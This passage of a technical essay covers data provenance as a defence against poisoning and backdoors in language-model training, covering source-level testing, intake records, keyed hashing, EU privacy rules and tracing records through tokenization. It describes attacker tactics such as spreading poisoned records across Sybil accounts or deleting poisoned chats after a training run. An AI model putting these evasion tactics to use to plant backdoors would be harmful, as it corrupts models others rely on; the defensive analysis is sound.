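### Comparing models with and without a source

A developer can also use provenance to judge a source without flagging any single record. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, grouped training data by origin, such as device or user account. For each group, they trained one model with it and one without it, then compared the two on a small set of trusted data. If the model without the group was more accurate, they removed the group. This takes far fewer training runs than testing each record separately, and the combined effect of 50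 bad records is easier to see than the effect of one.

The method also works, in principle, without trusted data. The developer sets aside half of each group's records for evaluation and, when testing a group, leaves that group's records out of the evaluation as well. Baracaldo and colleagues show why this exclusion matters in a small simulation of 200 honest and 30 poisoned points. When they removed the poisoned points from training but not from evaluation, measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 percent, because the better model's predictions no longer matched the attacker's false labels. When they removed the points from both, it rose to 93 percent. Without provenance, the developer wouldn't know which evaluation records to leave out.

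The main experiments used small classifiers and simulated sensors, with trusted data available. With a fifth of the devices compromised and ten records from each device, a model trained on all the data was no better than guessing, at 50 percent accuracy. Testing the data device by device raised this to 75 percent, while an established method that judges individual records reached only 51. Removing all the poisoned data would have given 90 percent. The benefit disappeared when most of the devices were compromised. In one mild attack, with a tenth of the devices compromised and 50 records from each, the test slightly lowered accuracy, to 83.4 percent from 85.8 with no defense. Wrongly removing an honest device also discards all of its data.

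The group test requires that contributors cannot forge the provenance and that sources act independently; Baracaldo and colleagues left collusion to future work. They also assumed that the attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy, so that removing any hostile source visibly improves it. A backdoor usually leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so a comparison on ordinary trusted data would usually miss it. Training a large language model once per contributor is infeasible, so a developer would have to estimate each group's effect by data attribution.

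Theory gives some idea of how much grouping can help at best. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied a simpler task, such as learning from many people's phones how often one word follows another. Each source supplies k records, and a share ε of the sources is hostile. If all honest sources follow the same pattern, no method can guarantee a total error in the estimated frequencies below

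ε / √(2k)

however many sources there are. Qiao and Valiant also gave a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit, and Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a fast one that works whenever fewer than half the sources are hostile. With 10 percent hostile sources, the limit is about 0.07 for one record per source and 0.01 for 50. A hostile source with many records can't push the estimate far without its own records looking unlike everyone else's. Real users also differ from one another, which raises the limit and gives an attacker more room to hide.

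### One attacker behind many accounts

All of these gains depend on the attacker supplying many records under one identifier. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that an attacker can insert malicious data into a system trained on user data "simply by creating a user account". Nothing limits the attacker to one account, and security researchers use the term "Sybil accounts" for multiple accounts that one actor controls and makes look independent.

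In the example with 1,000 poisoned records, spreading them over 1,000 accounts reduces the expected recall from 99.5 to 10 percent, even though the detector is unchanged. The two-hit rule, which protected honest users well, would find none of the attacker's accounts. Many attacks need so few records that splitting them this way doesn't require a vast operation. If the attacker used 278 accounts with one document each, a detector that finds one in ten would miss about 250 documents.

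The group test can fail with far fewer accounts. Suppose two accounts supply 500 poisoned records each, and the developer can detect the backdoor. Removing either account leaves 500 poisoned records and a working backdoor, so the developer wrongly clears both. In the image experiments by Goel and colleagues, retraining had no effect until at least 80 percent of the poisoned data had been removed, so the test would have exposed a single account only if it had supplied at least that share. The one-hit rule works better here because it doesn't depend on the model changing when an account is removed.

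A developer can sometimes regroup the data by something harder to multiply than accounts. Baracaldo and colleagues mention location and firmware version as alternatives, and checks at sign-up may reveal other links between accounts. If the 1,000 Sybil accounts had posted from 20 devices, with 50 records from each, grouping by device would bring the expected recall back to 99.5 percent. This would also remove the records of innocent people who share those devices, and it would work only if the developer had stored a device code with each record when it arrived.

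## What to record when a contribution arrives

Developers can add a quality score or a topic label to a record years after collecting it. They usually can't do the same for the account it came from or the time it arrived, so they have to note these at intake. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide to protecting AI systems, likewise has origin tracking begin when data enters the system. A minimum intake record could have these fields:

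| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Contributor identifier | What else did the same contributor supply? |
| Time created and time received | Could this record have been in a given training run, and did it arrive in a burst with others? |
| Route | Did it come from a crawl, a chat product, a labeling vendor or a device, and what else came the same way? |
| Content hash | Is the stored copy still what arrived, and which other records are identical? |
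| Source address and revision | Where is the original, and which version did the developer copy? |
| License or consent | Did the developer have permission to train on it, and has that permission ended? |
| Prompt, response and model version (ratings only) | What exactly did the rater approve or reject? |

Ratings need the extra fields because a thumbs up can't be interpreted without the answer it refers to. In the voting attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, each vote looked ordinary, and only the requests and answers showed that one user kept approving the same false claim. The prompt has to include the earlier messages in the conversation, since they affect the answer. If the rater chose between two answers, the developer needs the rejected one too. The developer also needs the model version because users may have approved many bad answers from a faulty version, and the developer may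 want to set aside every rating of that version.

Here are two imaginary records, one from the shop that trains a chatbot on its customers' conversations and one from a developer that collects Wikipedia edits:

| Field | Chat rating | Wiki edit |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor identifier | C-7f3a91 | W-20be64 |
| Created | September 14, 2026, 08:31 UTC | August 29, 2026, 19:02 UTC |
| Received | September 14, 2026, 08:31 UTC | September 3, 2026, 11:40 UTC |
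| Route | Shop's chat app, rating button | Wikipedia dump of September 1, 2026 |
| Content hash | SHA-256: 5d0e…c217 | SHA-256: a94b…08fe |
| Source address and revision | Conversation 88213, sixth message | Article on paracetamol, revision 40172, replacing revision 40155 |
| License or consent | Training setting on, terms of July 2026 | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| Prompt | Full text of a question about sellers, with the four messages before it | None |
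| Response and vote | Full text of the answer, thumbs up | None |
| Model version | Shop chatbot 3.2 | None |

For the wiki edit, the developer could hold less personal data by leaving out the contributor identifier and using the revision number to find the account in Wikipedia's public history. However, finding everything one account wrote would then take a separate search on Wikipedia, and administrators there sometimes hide old revisions. A developer that keeps only the latest version of each page can still trace a sentence to an account if it has saved the revision number, by going back through earlier versions until the sentence disappears.

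### What hashes and signatures prove

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any text or file into a 256-bit code. If a stored record still produces the code from intake, it is for all practical purposes the same record. The hash doesn't show who wrote the text, when they wrote it, or whether it is true or poisoned. Adding a single space produces a different code, so hashes find exact copies but not near-copies.

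A hash protects against tampering only if the person who alters the record can't also replace the hash. A developer can make this harder by chaining the hashes of successive records:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(xᵢ))

where H is the hash function, xᵢ the record that arrives in position i, and ‖ stands for joining two codes end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones. If the developer gives the latest value to an outside party every day, nobody can later change or insert an old record without producing a mismatch.

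The chain can also still be checked after a record is deleted on request, because the check needs only the record's hash. But if the deleted text was short, someone could hash likely sentences until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the developer deletes the number with the text.

A digital signature shows that whoever held a certain private key approved this exact content. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the developer can't forge it, which protects contributors against false claims that they submitted something. It doesn't reveal who held the key or whether a thief used it. Signatures alone also don't stop Sybil accounts, because one person can create many keys. Chat users rarely sign their messages. The provider's server can sign the record instead, but that proves only that the provider recorded it. Signing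 can also endanger contributors who need to be able to deny writing something, because a signed message also convinces third parties.

### Tying a record to a contributor

A contributor identifier is only as reliable as the check used to issue it. If opening an account takes only a new email address, an attacker can create a thousand identifiers in a day. Stricter checks make this harder, but they also exclude some honest contributors.

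| Basis for the identifier | Cost | Who it excludes | Resistance to Sybil accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Almost none | Few people | Low: new accounts are cheap |
| Verified person | A fee or staff time per check, and sensitive documents to protect | People without accepted documents, and those who can't risk giving their name | High, though attackers can steal or rent identities |
| Device attestation | Low if the device maker already offers it | People with old, modified or unsupported devices | Medium: every extra identifier needs another device |
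| Anonymous credential | High: it needs a trusted issuer and new software | Anyone the issuer turns away | About as high as the issuer's own check |

Some chat companies already verify the identity of certain users. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company policies, Anthropic's privacy policy of September 2026 lists the data it uses to verify identity and detect fraud among Korean residents. The list includes name, birth date, sex and a "duplication information" code, which Korean services use to recognize a person who registers twice. Anthropic keeps this data until the user deletes the account. Under the policy, it can also send personal data to Persona, an American company, to detect fraud and abuse, and that data is kept for three years. Such checks could make Sybil accounts much rarer, but they create a file of names that someone could link to conversations.

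Device attestation reveals less about the contributor. A chip or the operating system confirms that the device is genuine without naming its owner, as with the phones in Google's federated learning. This makes an attack more expensive but not impossible, because an attacker can buy phones. A family that shares a tablet looks like one contributor. To link a device's contributions, the server also needs a stable identifier for the device, which attestation doesn't necessarily provide.

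An anonymous credential separates the identity check from the contributions. A bank or public office verifies a person once and issues a credential to their phone. The phone proves to a chat service that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also derives a code from a secret in the credential and the name of the service, so the person always has the same code at that service and a different one elsewhere. In a well-designed scheme, neither the service nor the issuer can work out the person's name from the code, but the holder can prove the code is theirs and so can still withdraw their data. Someone who loses the phone without a backup loses that ability, and people can lend or sell their credentials. Similar methods could hold clients accountable in federated learning without naming them.

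### Why a hashed email address is not anonymous

The easiest way to make a contributor identifier from an account is to hash the email address. The same address always produces the same hash, so the identifier links records well. Although the hash looks random, it doesn't hide the person, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

*Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a report for the Australian Bureau of Statistics, explains that a hash is irreversible only if the input was chosen at random from a set too large to search. Australians use fewer than 400,000 last names, and a computer can hash them all in seconds. In a live demonstration, the researchers found the name behind a volunteer's SHA-256 hash by searching a directory of Australian names. One graphics card can make a billion guesses per second, so it could also try all 10 billion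 possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds.

Email addresses are more varied, but attackers have long lists of real ones and can generate likely combinations. Gravatar, a service that displays the same profile picture on many websites, looked up each user's picture by a hash of their email address. In 2013, Dominique Bongard recovered 45 percent of the addresses behind such hashes on a well-known French political forum, according to Wordfence's *Gravatar Advisory* (2016). After a researcher published a way to collect Gravatar profiles in bulk in October 2020, others copied 167 million names, usernames and hashes. Have I Been Pwned's *Gravatar* reports that 114 million of the hashes were later cracked. People without the skills to recover an address from its hash could pay a marketing company $0.04 to do it, as Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan found in *Four cents to deanonymize*.

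Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have warned companies not to call hashed data anonymous. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counseling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook could then tell who was looking for therapy and use this to target advertisements.

A keyed hash prevents this kind of guessing. The developer computes

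code = HMAC(k, a)

where a is the email address or account number, k is a long random key and HMAC is a standard way of combining the two in a hash. The same account still gets the same code, but without the key nobody can test a guess. An attacker who tried to guess a 128-bit key at a billion attempts per second would need about 10²² years. In a comment on a post by the FTC (2012), Peter Swire pointed out that this also protects against a company's own staff, many of whom may see the codes but not the secret.

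The people who work with the data therefore must not have access to the key. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy regulators of EU countries, suggests in its draft *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) that a separate team process all incoming data first, so that everyone else receives only the coded version. The key can be stored in special hardware that computes codes without revealing the key. The company should limit how often anyone can request a code and log each request. Otherwise an employee with access to the system could get the codes for a list of addresses without ever seeing the key.

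The alternative is a lookup table that assigns each account a random code. The EDPB notes that the table is itself personal data, with at least one row per person, but is less exposed to later advances in code-breaking. A table also makes individual deletions easier. If one person withdraws, the company can find and delete their records and then delete their row without affecting anyone else, whereas deleting the key of a keyed hash cuts the link for everyone.

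The developer must also decide how much of a person's data each code should link. The EDPB distinguishes codes that link all of a person's data, codes that apply to one relationship, such as a customer relationship, and codes that change with every transaction. A company can also use a new key each day, so that it can link two records only if they arrived on the same day.

Changing contributor codes frequently protects privacy but also helps an attacker. If someone submits 50 poisoned records over ten key periods, they look like ten contributors with five records each. In the earlier detector example, this cuts expected recall from 99.5 to 41 percent. A stable code used only for training data, and unrelated to the codes in billing or customer support, seems a reasonable compromise.

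Replacing a contributor's name with a code does not hide identifying details in the text. A user may mention their employer in one conversation and a rare illness in another. Neither detail identifies them alone, but the contributor identifier links the two. The EDPB warns that linked records can identify a person even when the individual records do not.

### What European privacy law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats coded records as personal data if someone could reasonably reconnect them to a person. Whether that is possible can vary by organization. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, give the example of a hospital sending coded patient records to an independent research institute. The records are personal data for the hospital but may be anonymous for the institute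 if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. A contract forbidding the institute to try would not be enough by itself to make the records anonymous. A chatbot developer is usually in the hospital's position because it holds both the accounts and the coded chats.

The principle of data minimization allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Tracing poisoned records or honoring withdrawals is a better reason to record a contributor identifier than a vague expectation that it might be useful one day. The EDPB has listed detecting fraudulent content and improving threat detection among the interests that can justify processing personal data in AI development. A developer could make a similar argument for recording provenance, but it would have to show that nothing less intrusive would work as well and that its interest outweighs the risk to users.

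Storage limitation means a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires. The right to erasure lets a person demand that a company delete their data, for example when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. The right has exceptions, including for data that a company needs in a legal dispute.

For web text, the regulators want a good record of the page but not necessarily of its author. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft from July, recommend that companies record when they collected each item and, where possible, publish a searchable list of the web addresses. They also recommend removing personal data or replacing it with codes where feasible. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that doesn't need to know who people are for its purpose doesn't have to keep extra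 information just to identify them. If it can't identify someone, it doesn't have to grant that person's request for access or erasure unless the person supplies the information needed to identify them.

A developer can thus comply with the law and still be unable to find one contributor's comments across different websites. The guidelines suggest an opt-out list as an additional safeguard, but this requires contributors to give the developer the details that identify them on particular sites, possibly before the developer collects any data.

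According to the draft, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current technology. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB had already rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. The new guidelines are most specific about sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions, that a crawler collects by accident. The developer should delete such data from the dataset as soon as anyone identifies it. If the finished model reveals it, the developer should immediately block the output, for example with a filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. The EDPB adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion.

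*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary published on the law blog Privacy World, welcomes the admission in the draft that developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model forget it, but objects that the draft's requirements don't always account for these limits. The output filter is the weakest part of the advice for someone trying to remove a poisoned record, because it leaves the record's effect in the weights. It can block a known phone number, but a backdoor may produce outputs that no one has thought to block.

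### How long chat companies keep the data

The main chat providers publish different retention periods for different copies of a conversation. This table combines Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's help page and several Google pages, including Google's *Gemini*:

| Company | Ordinary chats | Copies used for training or review | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deleted from storage within 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 5 years without identifying details, if the user allows training; 5 years for feedback | Up to 2 years for chats flagged as violations, up to 7 years for their safety scores |
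| OpenAI | Deleted within 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions for security and legal duties | The 30-day rule does not cover chats already separated from the account | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Google | Deleted automatically after 18 months by default | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen, separated from the account | Up to 72 hours if the user has turned activity off |

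The 72-hour figure comes from Google's March 2025 notice. Anthropic (2025) introduced the five-year period when it asked existing users to choose whether to allow training.

Under these terms, a training copy can outlast its link to the account, sometimes by years. For removing harmful data, how long the link is kept matters as much as how long the text is kept. Anthropic does not say on its page whether a chat stripped of identifying details still has a code connecting it to the same user's other chats. If it does, an investigator could remove a hostile user's records as a group for up to five years. If not, the company would have five years of text with no links between conversations.

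The safety scores can outlast the flagged chats by five years. A company might then know that its software flagged a conversation as harmful but have no way to check whether the flag was correct.

Anthropic also states that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but not out of models already trained or training runs in progress. An attacker can exploit this by submitting poisoned conversations, waiting for a training run and then deleting them. The deletion request looks the same as one from an honest user who is embarrassed by a chat. Unless the safety system has flagged the chats, they disappear from ordinary storage within 30 days, while their effect on the model remains.

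Courts can override the published retention periods, and users can't know in advance whether a lawsuit will lengthen a short one. When The New York Times demanded users' chats in its copyright lawsuit, OpenAI told users that a court order could affect their data but did not change their control over its use in training.

### Who may look up a contributor

Most removal work doesn't require anyone's name. An investigator who has found one poisoned record can find the others with the same code without access to the key or the lookup table. A withdrawal goes from person to code, at the person's own request. The user logs in, and the system computes their code and adds the matching records to the forget set. Going from a suspicious code to a person is the dangerous query, and a developer needs it only to close an account or report a crime.

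Investigators can search by code as part of their daily work, but identifying the person behind a code could require a written reason and approval from two people in different departments. The EDPB suggests splitting the secret among different organizations so that none could link a code to a person alone. It also wants vetted staff to run such systems. A log of queries helps only if somebody outside the investigating team reads it.

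Strict rules also protect people from wrongful accusation. In the earlier example with 20 hostile accounts, acting on a single flag would also have implicated about 490 honest ones. Leaving honest users' chats out of the next training run does them little harm, but closing their accounts or giving their names to the police could do a great deal. These steps should require much stronger evidence, and the person should have a chance to answer it.

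Even a correct match identifies only an account. Someone may have stolen the password, or the user may have pasted in poisoned text from a website without knowing it was poisoned. The stored prompt and response can support such an explanation, which is a reason to keep them as long as any penalty based on them lasts.

Some contributors can be harmed just by being identified. Wikipedia allows people who edit controversial articles to use a second account so that their family or colleagues don't recognize them. *Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums* (2022) shows that the timing of edits can undo this protection, because people tend to do several tasks in one sitting, so edits from two accounts within a short period suggest that one person made both. The exact time in an intake record can therefore help identify a contributor even without a name. A developer can put only the date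 in the working copy and keep the exact time in the restricted one.

IP addresses are riskier still. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) notes that anyone can look up an address's approximate location in free databases, and that an internet provider can connect it to a household. Times Higher Education's *‘Toxic’ anonymous online posts linked to university IP addresses* describes how researchers worked backwards from partial hash codes to IP addresses on EJMR, an anonymous forum for economists. They wanted to study abusive posts, but the method works equally well on a user who has reported misconduct by a professor.

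The EDPB advises companies not to assume that nobody would be motivated to identify someone. Its list of people who might try includes rogue employees, cybercriminals, and domestic and foreign intelligence agencies. A whistleblower who asks a chatbot to help draft a complaint, or a dissident who corrects an article about a massacre, may face a government that can order the company to run the query. Internal approval rules do not protect data from such an order, so the company can protect it only by deleting it or never collecting it.

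### Long retention or early deletion

Keeping contributor codes for a long time helps because harm is often discovered late. A backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses the trigger, and by then the company may have trained several generations of models on the same poisoned records. If the company deleted the codes after 30 days, it could still remove the records that attribution finds, but not the others from the same source. It also could not honor a late withdrawal or show an accused user what their account had submitted.

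The case for deleting identity records early is that the risk to users grows with every month of storage, while few of the records will ever matter to an investigation. Almost all contributors are honest, and a theft or court order would expose them along with the attacker. The EDPB also warns that people may censor themselves if they feel watched. A company that keeps the link between contributions and users for years can't promise anonymity or tell a court that it is unable to identify a user.

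The choice is less absolute than it sounds, because a developer can delete different parts of the intake record at different times.

| What the developer deletes | What it can still do | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The key or lookup table | Remove all existing records that share a code | Find a person's records when they ask to withdraw, or connect old records to new ones from the same account |
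| The codes as well | Remove individual records that attribution finds | Find a contributor's other records, or limit how many come from one contributor |
| The text, but not the hash or code | Recognize an exact copy that turns up elsewhere | Reread the record, estimate its effect on the model or use it in retraining |

The company could delete the lookup table after a year or two and keep the codes and the text for as long as any model trained on them is in use. This would preserve most of what an investigator needs and remove the link to names fairly soon, though the text could still identify some people. After the table is gone, the company could still remove an attacker's records as a group, but it could not find the records of an honest user who later wants to withdraw. An anonymous credential would solve this problem by letting the user keep the link. With ordinary accounts, the company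 could instead warn users before it deletes the table and give them a last chance to withdraw.

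## Keeping the link through cleaning, tokenization and packing

An intake record describes a contribution as it arrived. Before training, software drops some records, rewrites others, converts the remaining text into numeric tokens and joins them end to end. Any of these steps can separate a text from its contributor identifier. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for language models, calls the history of such changes "lineage" and the origin of the data "provenance". A developer needs records of both to trace a training sequence back to an account.

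### Where the link breaks

Deduplication could break the link between contributor W-20be64 and their edit to the paracetamol article. Suppose a health website has copied the article, and the software keeps the website's copy because the crawler fetched it later. The surviving text has a web address but no contributor identifier. If the contributor withdraws, a search for W-20be64 finds only the record that the software dropped, while the same sentence remains in the training data. Deleting the surviving copy may not help, because another copy can take its place the next time the developer builds the dataset. To prevent both problems, the developer needs a list of every copy in each group of duplicates, including the dropped ones.

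Links that rely on a hash taken at intake break when software edits the record, for example by masking a phone number or stripping formatting codes. A record number survives these edits if each step copies it from input to output. The developer also needs to log which records are filtered out, because records that never reached the model don't belong in the forget set.

Tokenization and packing usually remove whatever link is left. OLMo-core, the training software for the Olmo models, has a function, described in *data.utils*, that can save each document's start and end positions but not its author. Xue (2026) notes in *OriginBlame* that the tokenizing tools in Datatrove and Megatron-LM, two other programs for preparing training data, also keep document boundaries and discard author information.

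Megatron's data software keeps three lists that let a developer trace a training sequence back to its document numbers: the shuffled order of the documents, the document and position at which each sequence starts, and the order in which training uses the sequences. In the example in NVIDIA's *datasets package*, the software's documentation, sequences are 1,024 tokens long, and sequence 3 contains documents 9, 6 and 7 and the first 300 tokens of document 5. The other 1,000 tokens of document 5 are in sequence 4. Training uses sequence 4 first and sequence 3 tenth, so the model sees the end of document 5 before the beginning. To trace a sequence to a contributor, the developer also needs a list that matches each document number to an intake record.

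| Step | What breaks the link | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | One of several copies survives | All copies in the group, with their contributor identifiers |
| Filtering | The record disappears | The record number and the rule that removed it |
| Editing | The hash changes | The old hash, the new hash and the software version |
| Mixing | The developer uses part of a source or repeats it | The records used, and how often |
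| Tokenization | Text becomes numbers | The tokenizer and the number of tokens in each record |
| Packing | A sequence holds several records or a piece of one | The sequence number and each record's position in it |
| Training | Each step adds up many sequences | The sequences in each batch, and the nearest checkpoints |

### Batches and checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. If the developer knows when training first used a poisoned record, they can tell which checkpoints are still clean and which released models the record could have affected.

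The developer can store the contents of every batch or recompute them when needed. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* describes a training program in which the data at any step depends only on a random seed, the step number and each machine's share of the data. Recomputing takes almost no storage, but it works only if nothing else has changed. According to MaxText's documentation, a different file list, tokenizer or sequence length would silently produce different batches, so the software hashes these settings to detect changes. A developer that removes one contributor's text and rebuilds the files may therefore be unable to work out which data its older models were trained on, unless it has kept the old index or a stored log.

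Some developers of open models publish this information. *OLMo* (2024) came with tools for inspecting the data at each training step and with checkpoints every 1,000 steps. *LLM360 K2* (2025) came with its exact training sequence, split into chunks that match the checkpoints. *OPEN-1B* (2026) was trained using operations that give the same result each time, with a checkpoint saved every 100 steps, so that outsiders can recompute individual stretches of training.

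The log can be small. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) stored 32 bytes for each small group of examples processed together, including the random seed, the learning rate (the size of the training step) and the step number, plus an ordered list of record identifiers. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037 percent of the size of one checkpoint. Abdullah X used the log and a clean checkpoint to repeat the training without a random 5 percent of the records. All of the almost 2.8 billion resulting parameters matched those from a separate reference run exactly. However, the experiments used a single graphics processor, and the method can't reconstruct an unlogged run.

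Knowing the last clean checkpoint saves little work if the poisoned records are scattered. When m records are spread at random over a training run that uses each record once, the developer must repeat on average about

m / (m + 1)

of the run, even with a checkpoint just before the earliest one. For a single record this is half the run, for 20 records 95 percent, and for the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues 99.6 percent. Even if an attacker submits all the records on one afternoon, shuffling spreads them out.

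*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes a system that connects the training log to individual users. It gives each user a code and logs whether each of that user's records was used for training or testing, when the model processed it, and how much it contributed to selected predictions at certain checkpoints. It also publishes a combined hash of the log entries on a blockchain to expose tampering. Chen and colleagues tested the system on models much smaller than a chatbot. Estimating contributions takes by far the most computation, and the amount grows with the number of records, checkpoints, predictions and parameters. A chatbot developer could log the events during training and estimate contributions only when something goes wrong.

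### How OriginBlame turns a withdrawal into a forget set

Xue's OriginBlame, released in July 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to carry a contributor's identity through to the packed training data. It relies on a source that already records who wrote each text, such as Wikipedia's page histories, and preserves that information through processing. The developer adds one function call where the software writes each training record to disk.

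The system stores three linked layers:

- The author layer has an entry for each contributor, with a name, an email address, an identifier and a field that shows whether the person has withdrawn.
- The section layer has an entry for each source, such as a Wikipedia page, with its location, license, year and list of authors.
- The record layer, which Xue calls the document index, has an entry for each finished training record, with its hash, its file and the sections it came from.

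A separate token index covers the packed data. For each document, it stores the number of tokens and the same links to sections. Since the entries are in the same order as the documents, the software can calculate where document i starts:

sᵢ = n₁ + n₂ + … + nᵢ₋₁

where n is the number of tokens in each earlier document. It doesn't have to store an author for every token.

When someone withdraws, the developer changes only the field in that person's author entry. The next query finds all sections that list the person, then all training records that came from those sections, and returns the records' files and hashes as the forget set. For packed data, the software produces a row with one digit per document in the token index, 1 for documents to forget and 0 for the rest. Changing the field back cancels the withdrawal. The developer deletes the text from the data files with a separate command,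 which works only on records already marked as withdrawn.

Xue tested the system on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. The main question was how much a developer would have to delete if it knew only that a person had contributed somewhere in the dataset. Xue measured this on 10,000 of the pages as

over-deletion = pages in the dataset / pages linked to the contributor

Deleting everything would remove 101 times as much as necessary for a contributor linked to 99 pages, and 1.3 times as much for a bot linked to 7,953 pages. The paper's abstract presents these numbers as a reduction from 101 to 1.3, but they describe two different contributors, both without record-level tracking. They also follow directly from each contributor's share of the pages, so they show how much unnecessary deletion tracking could avoid, not how accurate OriginBlame is. Since each training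 record came from exactly one page, a developer who kept every page in its own file, with a list of its editors, could have found the same records.

In another test, Xue deliberately damaged the links by altering 10 percent of the records, deleting 5 percent and inserting 5 percent. OriginBlame looked first for identical hashes and then for records with a similar meaning. It linked between 96 and 98 percent of the resulting records to an earlier one, but most of these had not changed. In the largest test, about 15,000 records no longer had a matching hash, and the similarity search linked 88 percent of them. Only about 10,000 of those 15,000 were altered originals, so at least 3,000 of the links must belong to inserted records. The inserted records were altered copies of existing text, so their links may well be right, but the test counted matches without checking them. Logging the old and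 new hash during each edit would remove the need to guess.

Tracking slowed data preparation by 1.3 to 4 percent with one common processing program and by 2.1 to 19 percent with another. Storage grew by 23 to 33 percent. Finding all of one contributor's records in the full dataset took less than a tenth of a second. But the dataset had only 712 million tokens, and the Olmo 3 mix has more than 8,000 times as many. On source code from the Linux kernel, storage grew by at most 6 percent, but tracking slowed the second program by 26 to 41 percent because the files are short and quick to process.

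OriginBlame can't add links to a dataset that a developer has already processed without them. It also connects only the original source and the final record, so it doesn't by itself track copies dropped along the way. To protect contributors, Xue suggests that developers delete names and email addresses and keep only the identifier, but the identifier is a SHA-256 hash of the name and address. Chen and colleagues also use an ordinary SHA-256 hash for their user codes. Both hashes have the same weakness as Gravatar's, so a keyed hash would be safer.

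### Does a more precise list help?

Xue also tested whether the lists improve unlearning. Xue fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers that another model had written from 10,000 of the Wikipedia pages, then tried to remove three contributors, one at a time, with two approximate unlearning methods. The forget set contained the records linked to the contributor, a broader selection based on shared pages, or the same number of random records.

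With one method, removing the linked records damaged the rest of the model's knowledge less than removing random records did. Perplexity on the remaining data rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 for the linked records, and to between 7.4 and 7.5 for the random ones. For two of the three contributors, the broader selection did even less damage. For the same two, the model also forgot less of the linked records than of the random ones, which may explain part of the difference. Text overlap with the correct answers, another measure of damage, showed no consistent advantage for the linked records. The other method removed very little, whichever list was used.

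Much of the content was still in the model. Before unlearning, the model could reconstruct 76 percent of the answers when given part of a prompt. After the more effective method, it could reconstruct between 50 and 88 percent of the answers linked to the contributor. Xue suggests that the model's knowledge wasn't confined to individual records, since many Wikipedia pages repeat the same facts, but adds that the unlearning may have been too weak. Each result comes from a single run, and the remaining data differed with each list, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Random lists are also a weak baseline because no developer would delete random records, and Xue did not compare the provenance lists with lists from data attribution or a text search.

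### When many people wrote the same record

InternetArchiveBot, the bot linked to 79.5 percent of the pages, mainly repairs dead links by pointing them to archived copies, and it wrote almost none of the articles' text. If its operator withdrew, OriginBlame would put about four fifths of the dataset in the forget set. Every page linked to the four contributors in the over-deletion test also had other authors, so each withdrawal would remove other people's work.

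The test defines an author too broadly. Xue took the latest text of each page and the names of everyone who had ever edited it, so someone whose only sentence was removed years ago still counts as an author of the whole page. The token index doesn't solve this, because all the tokens in a document have the same list of authors.

A more precise system would store which part of the text each person wrote. WikiWho, a 2014 system that Xue includes in a comparison, attributes each word on a page to an editor. A developer could use such data to record where each contribution starts and ends when it collects the text, then convert those positions to token positions during tokenization. It could then remove one poisoned sentence and keep the rest of the article. This requires the page's edit history, which most developers don't collect.

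Even then, the developer needs a rule for text that several people have written or edited. OriginBlame gives someone who wrote one line of a record the same right to withdraw it as someone who wrote all of it. An attacker could exploit this by fixing a comma on thousands of good pages and then asking for their removal. For withdrawals, it seems more reasonable to remove only the passages a person wrote and keep the rest if it still makes sense. In an investigation, a list of everyone who wrote or edited a page is a useful starting point, as long as nobody treats each person on it as a suspect.

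Xue used a tool that shows who last changed each line for the 1,000 most frequently changed files in the Linux test. Removing every one of these files that Linus Torvalds, the kernel's founder, had worked on would have deleted nine times as many lines as necessary. Across all 44,222 files, the factor was 1.3, probably in part because Xue attributed most of the other files as a whole.

### Removal by file or repository

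Many developers already use version control for datasets. Programs such as DVC and LakeFS save each version, so a developer can check which one it used for a model and restore it. In Xue's comparison, these programs track files, tables or whole datasets but not individual contributors. If one file contains chats from thousands of customers, the developer can see when the file changed but not which lines came from one customer. Dolt, a database with version control, records who last changed each row, which on Wikipedia would often be a bot.

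The project behind The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code from GitHub, uses the usernames it already has to handle removal requests. *The Stack* (2022) describes how developers could request the removal of all public repositories (project folders) under their username. It leaves requests for single files, and for contributions to other people's repositories, to future work. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), people use a search page to check whether the dataset includes their repositories, then send a request from their GitHub account. The project can check the request automatically because the username must match, and it stores the request so that the code stays out of future versions.

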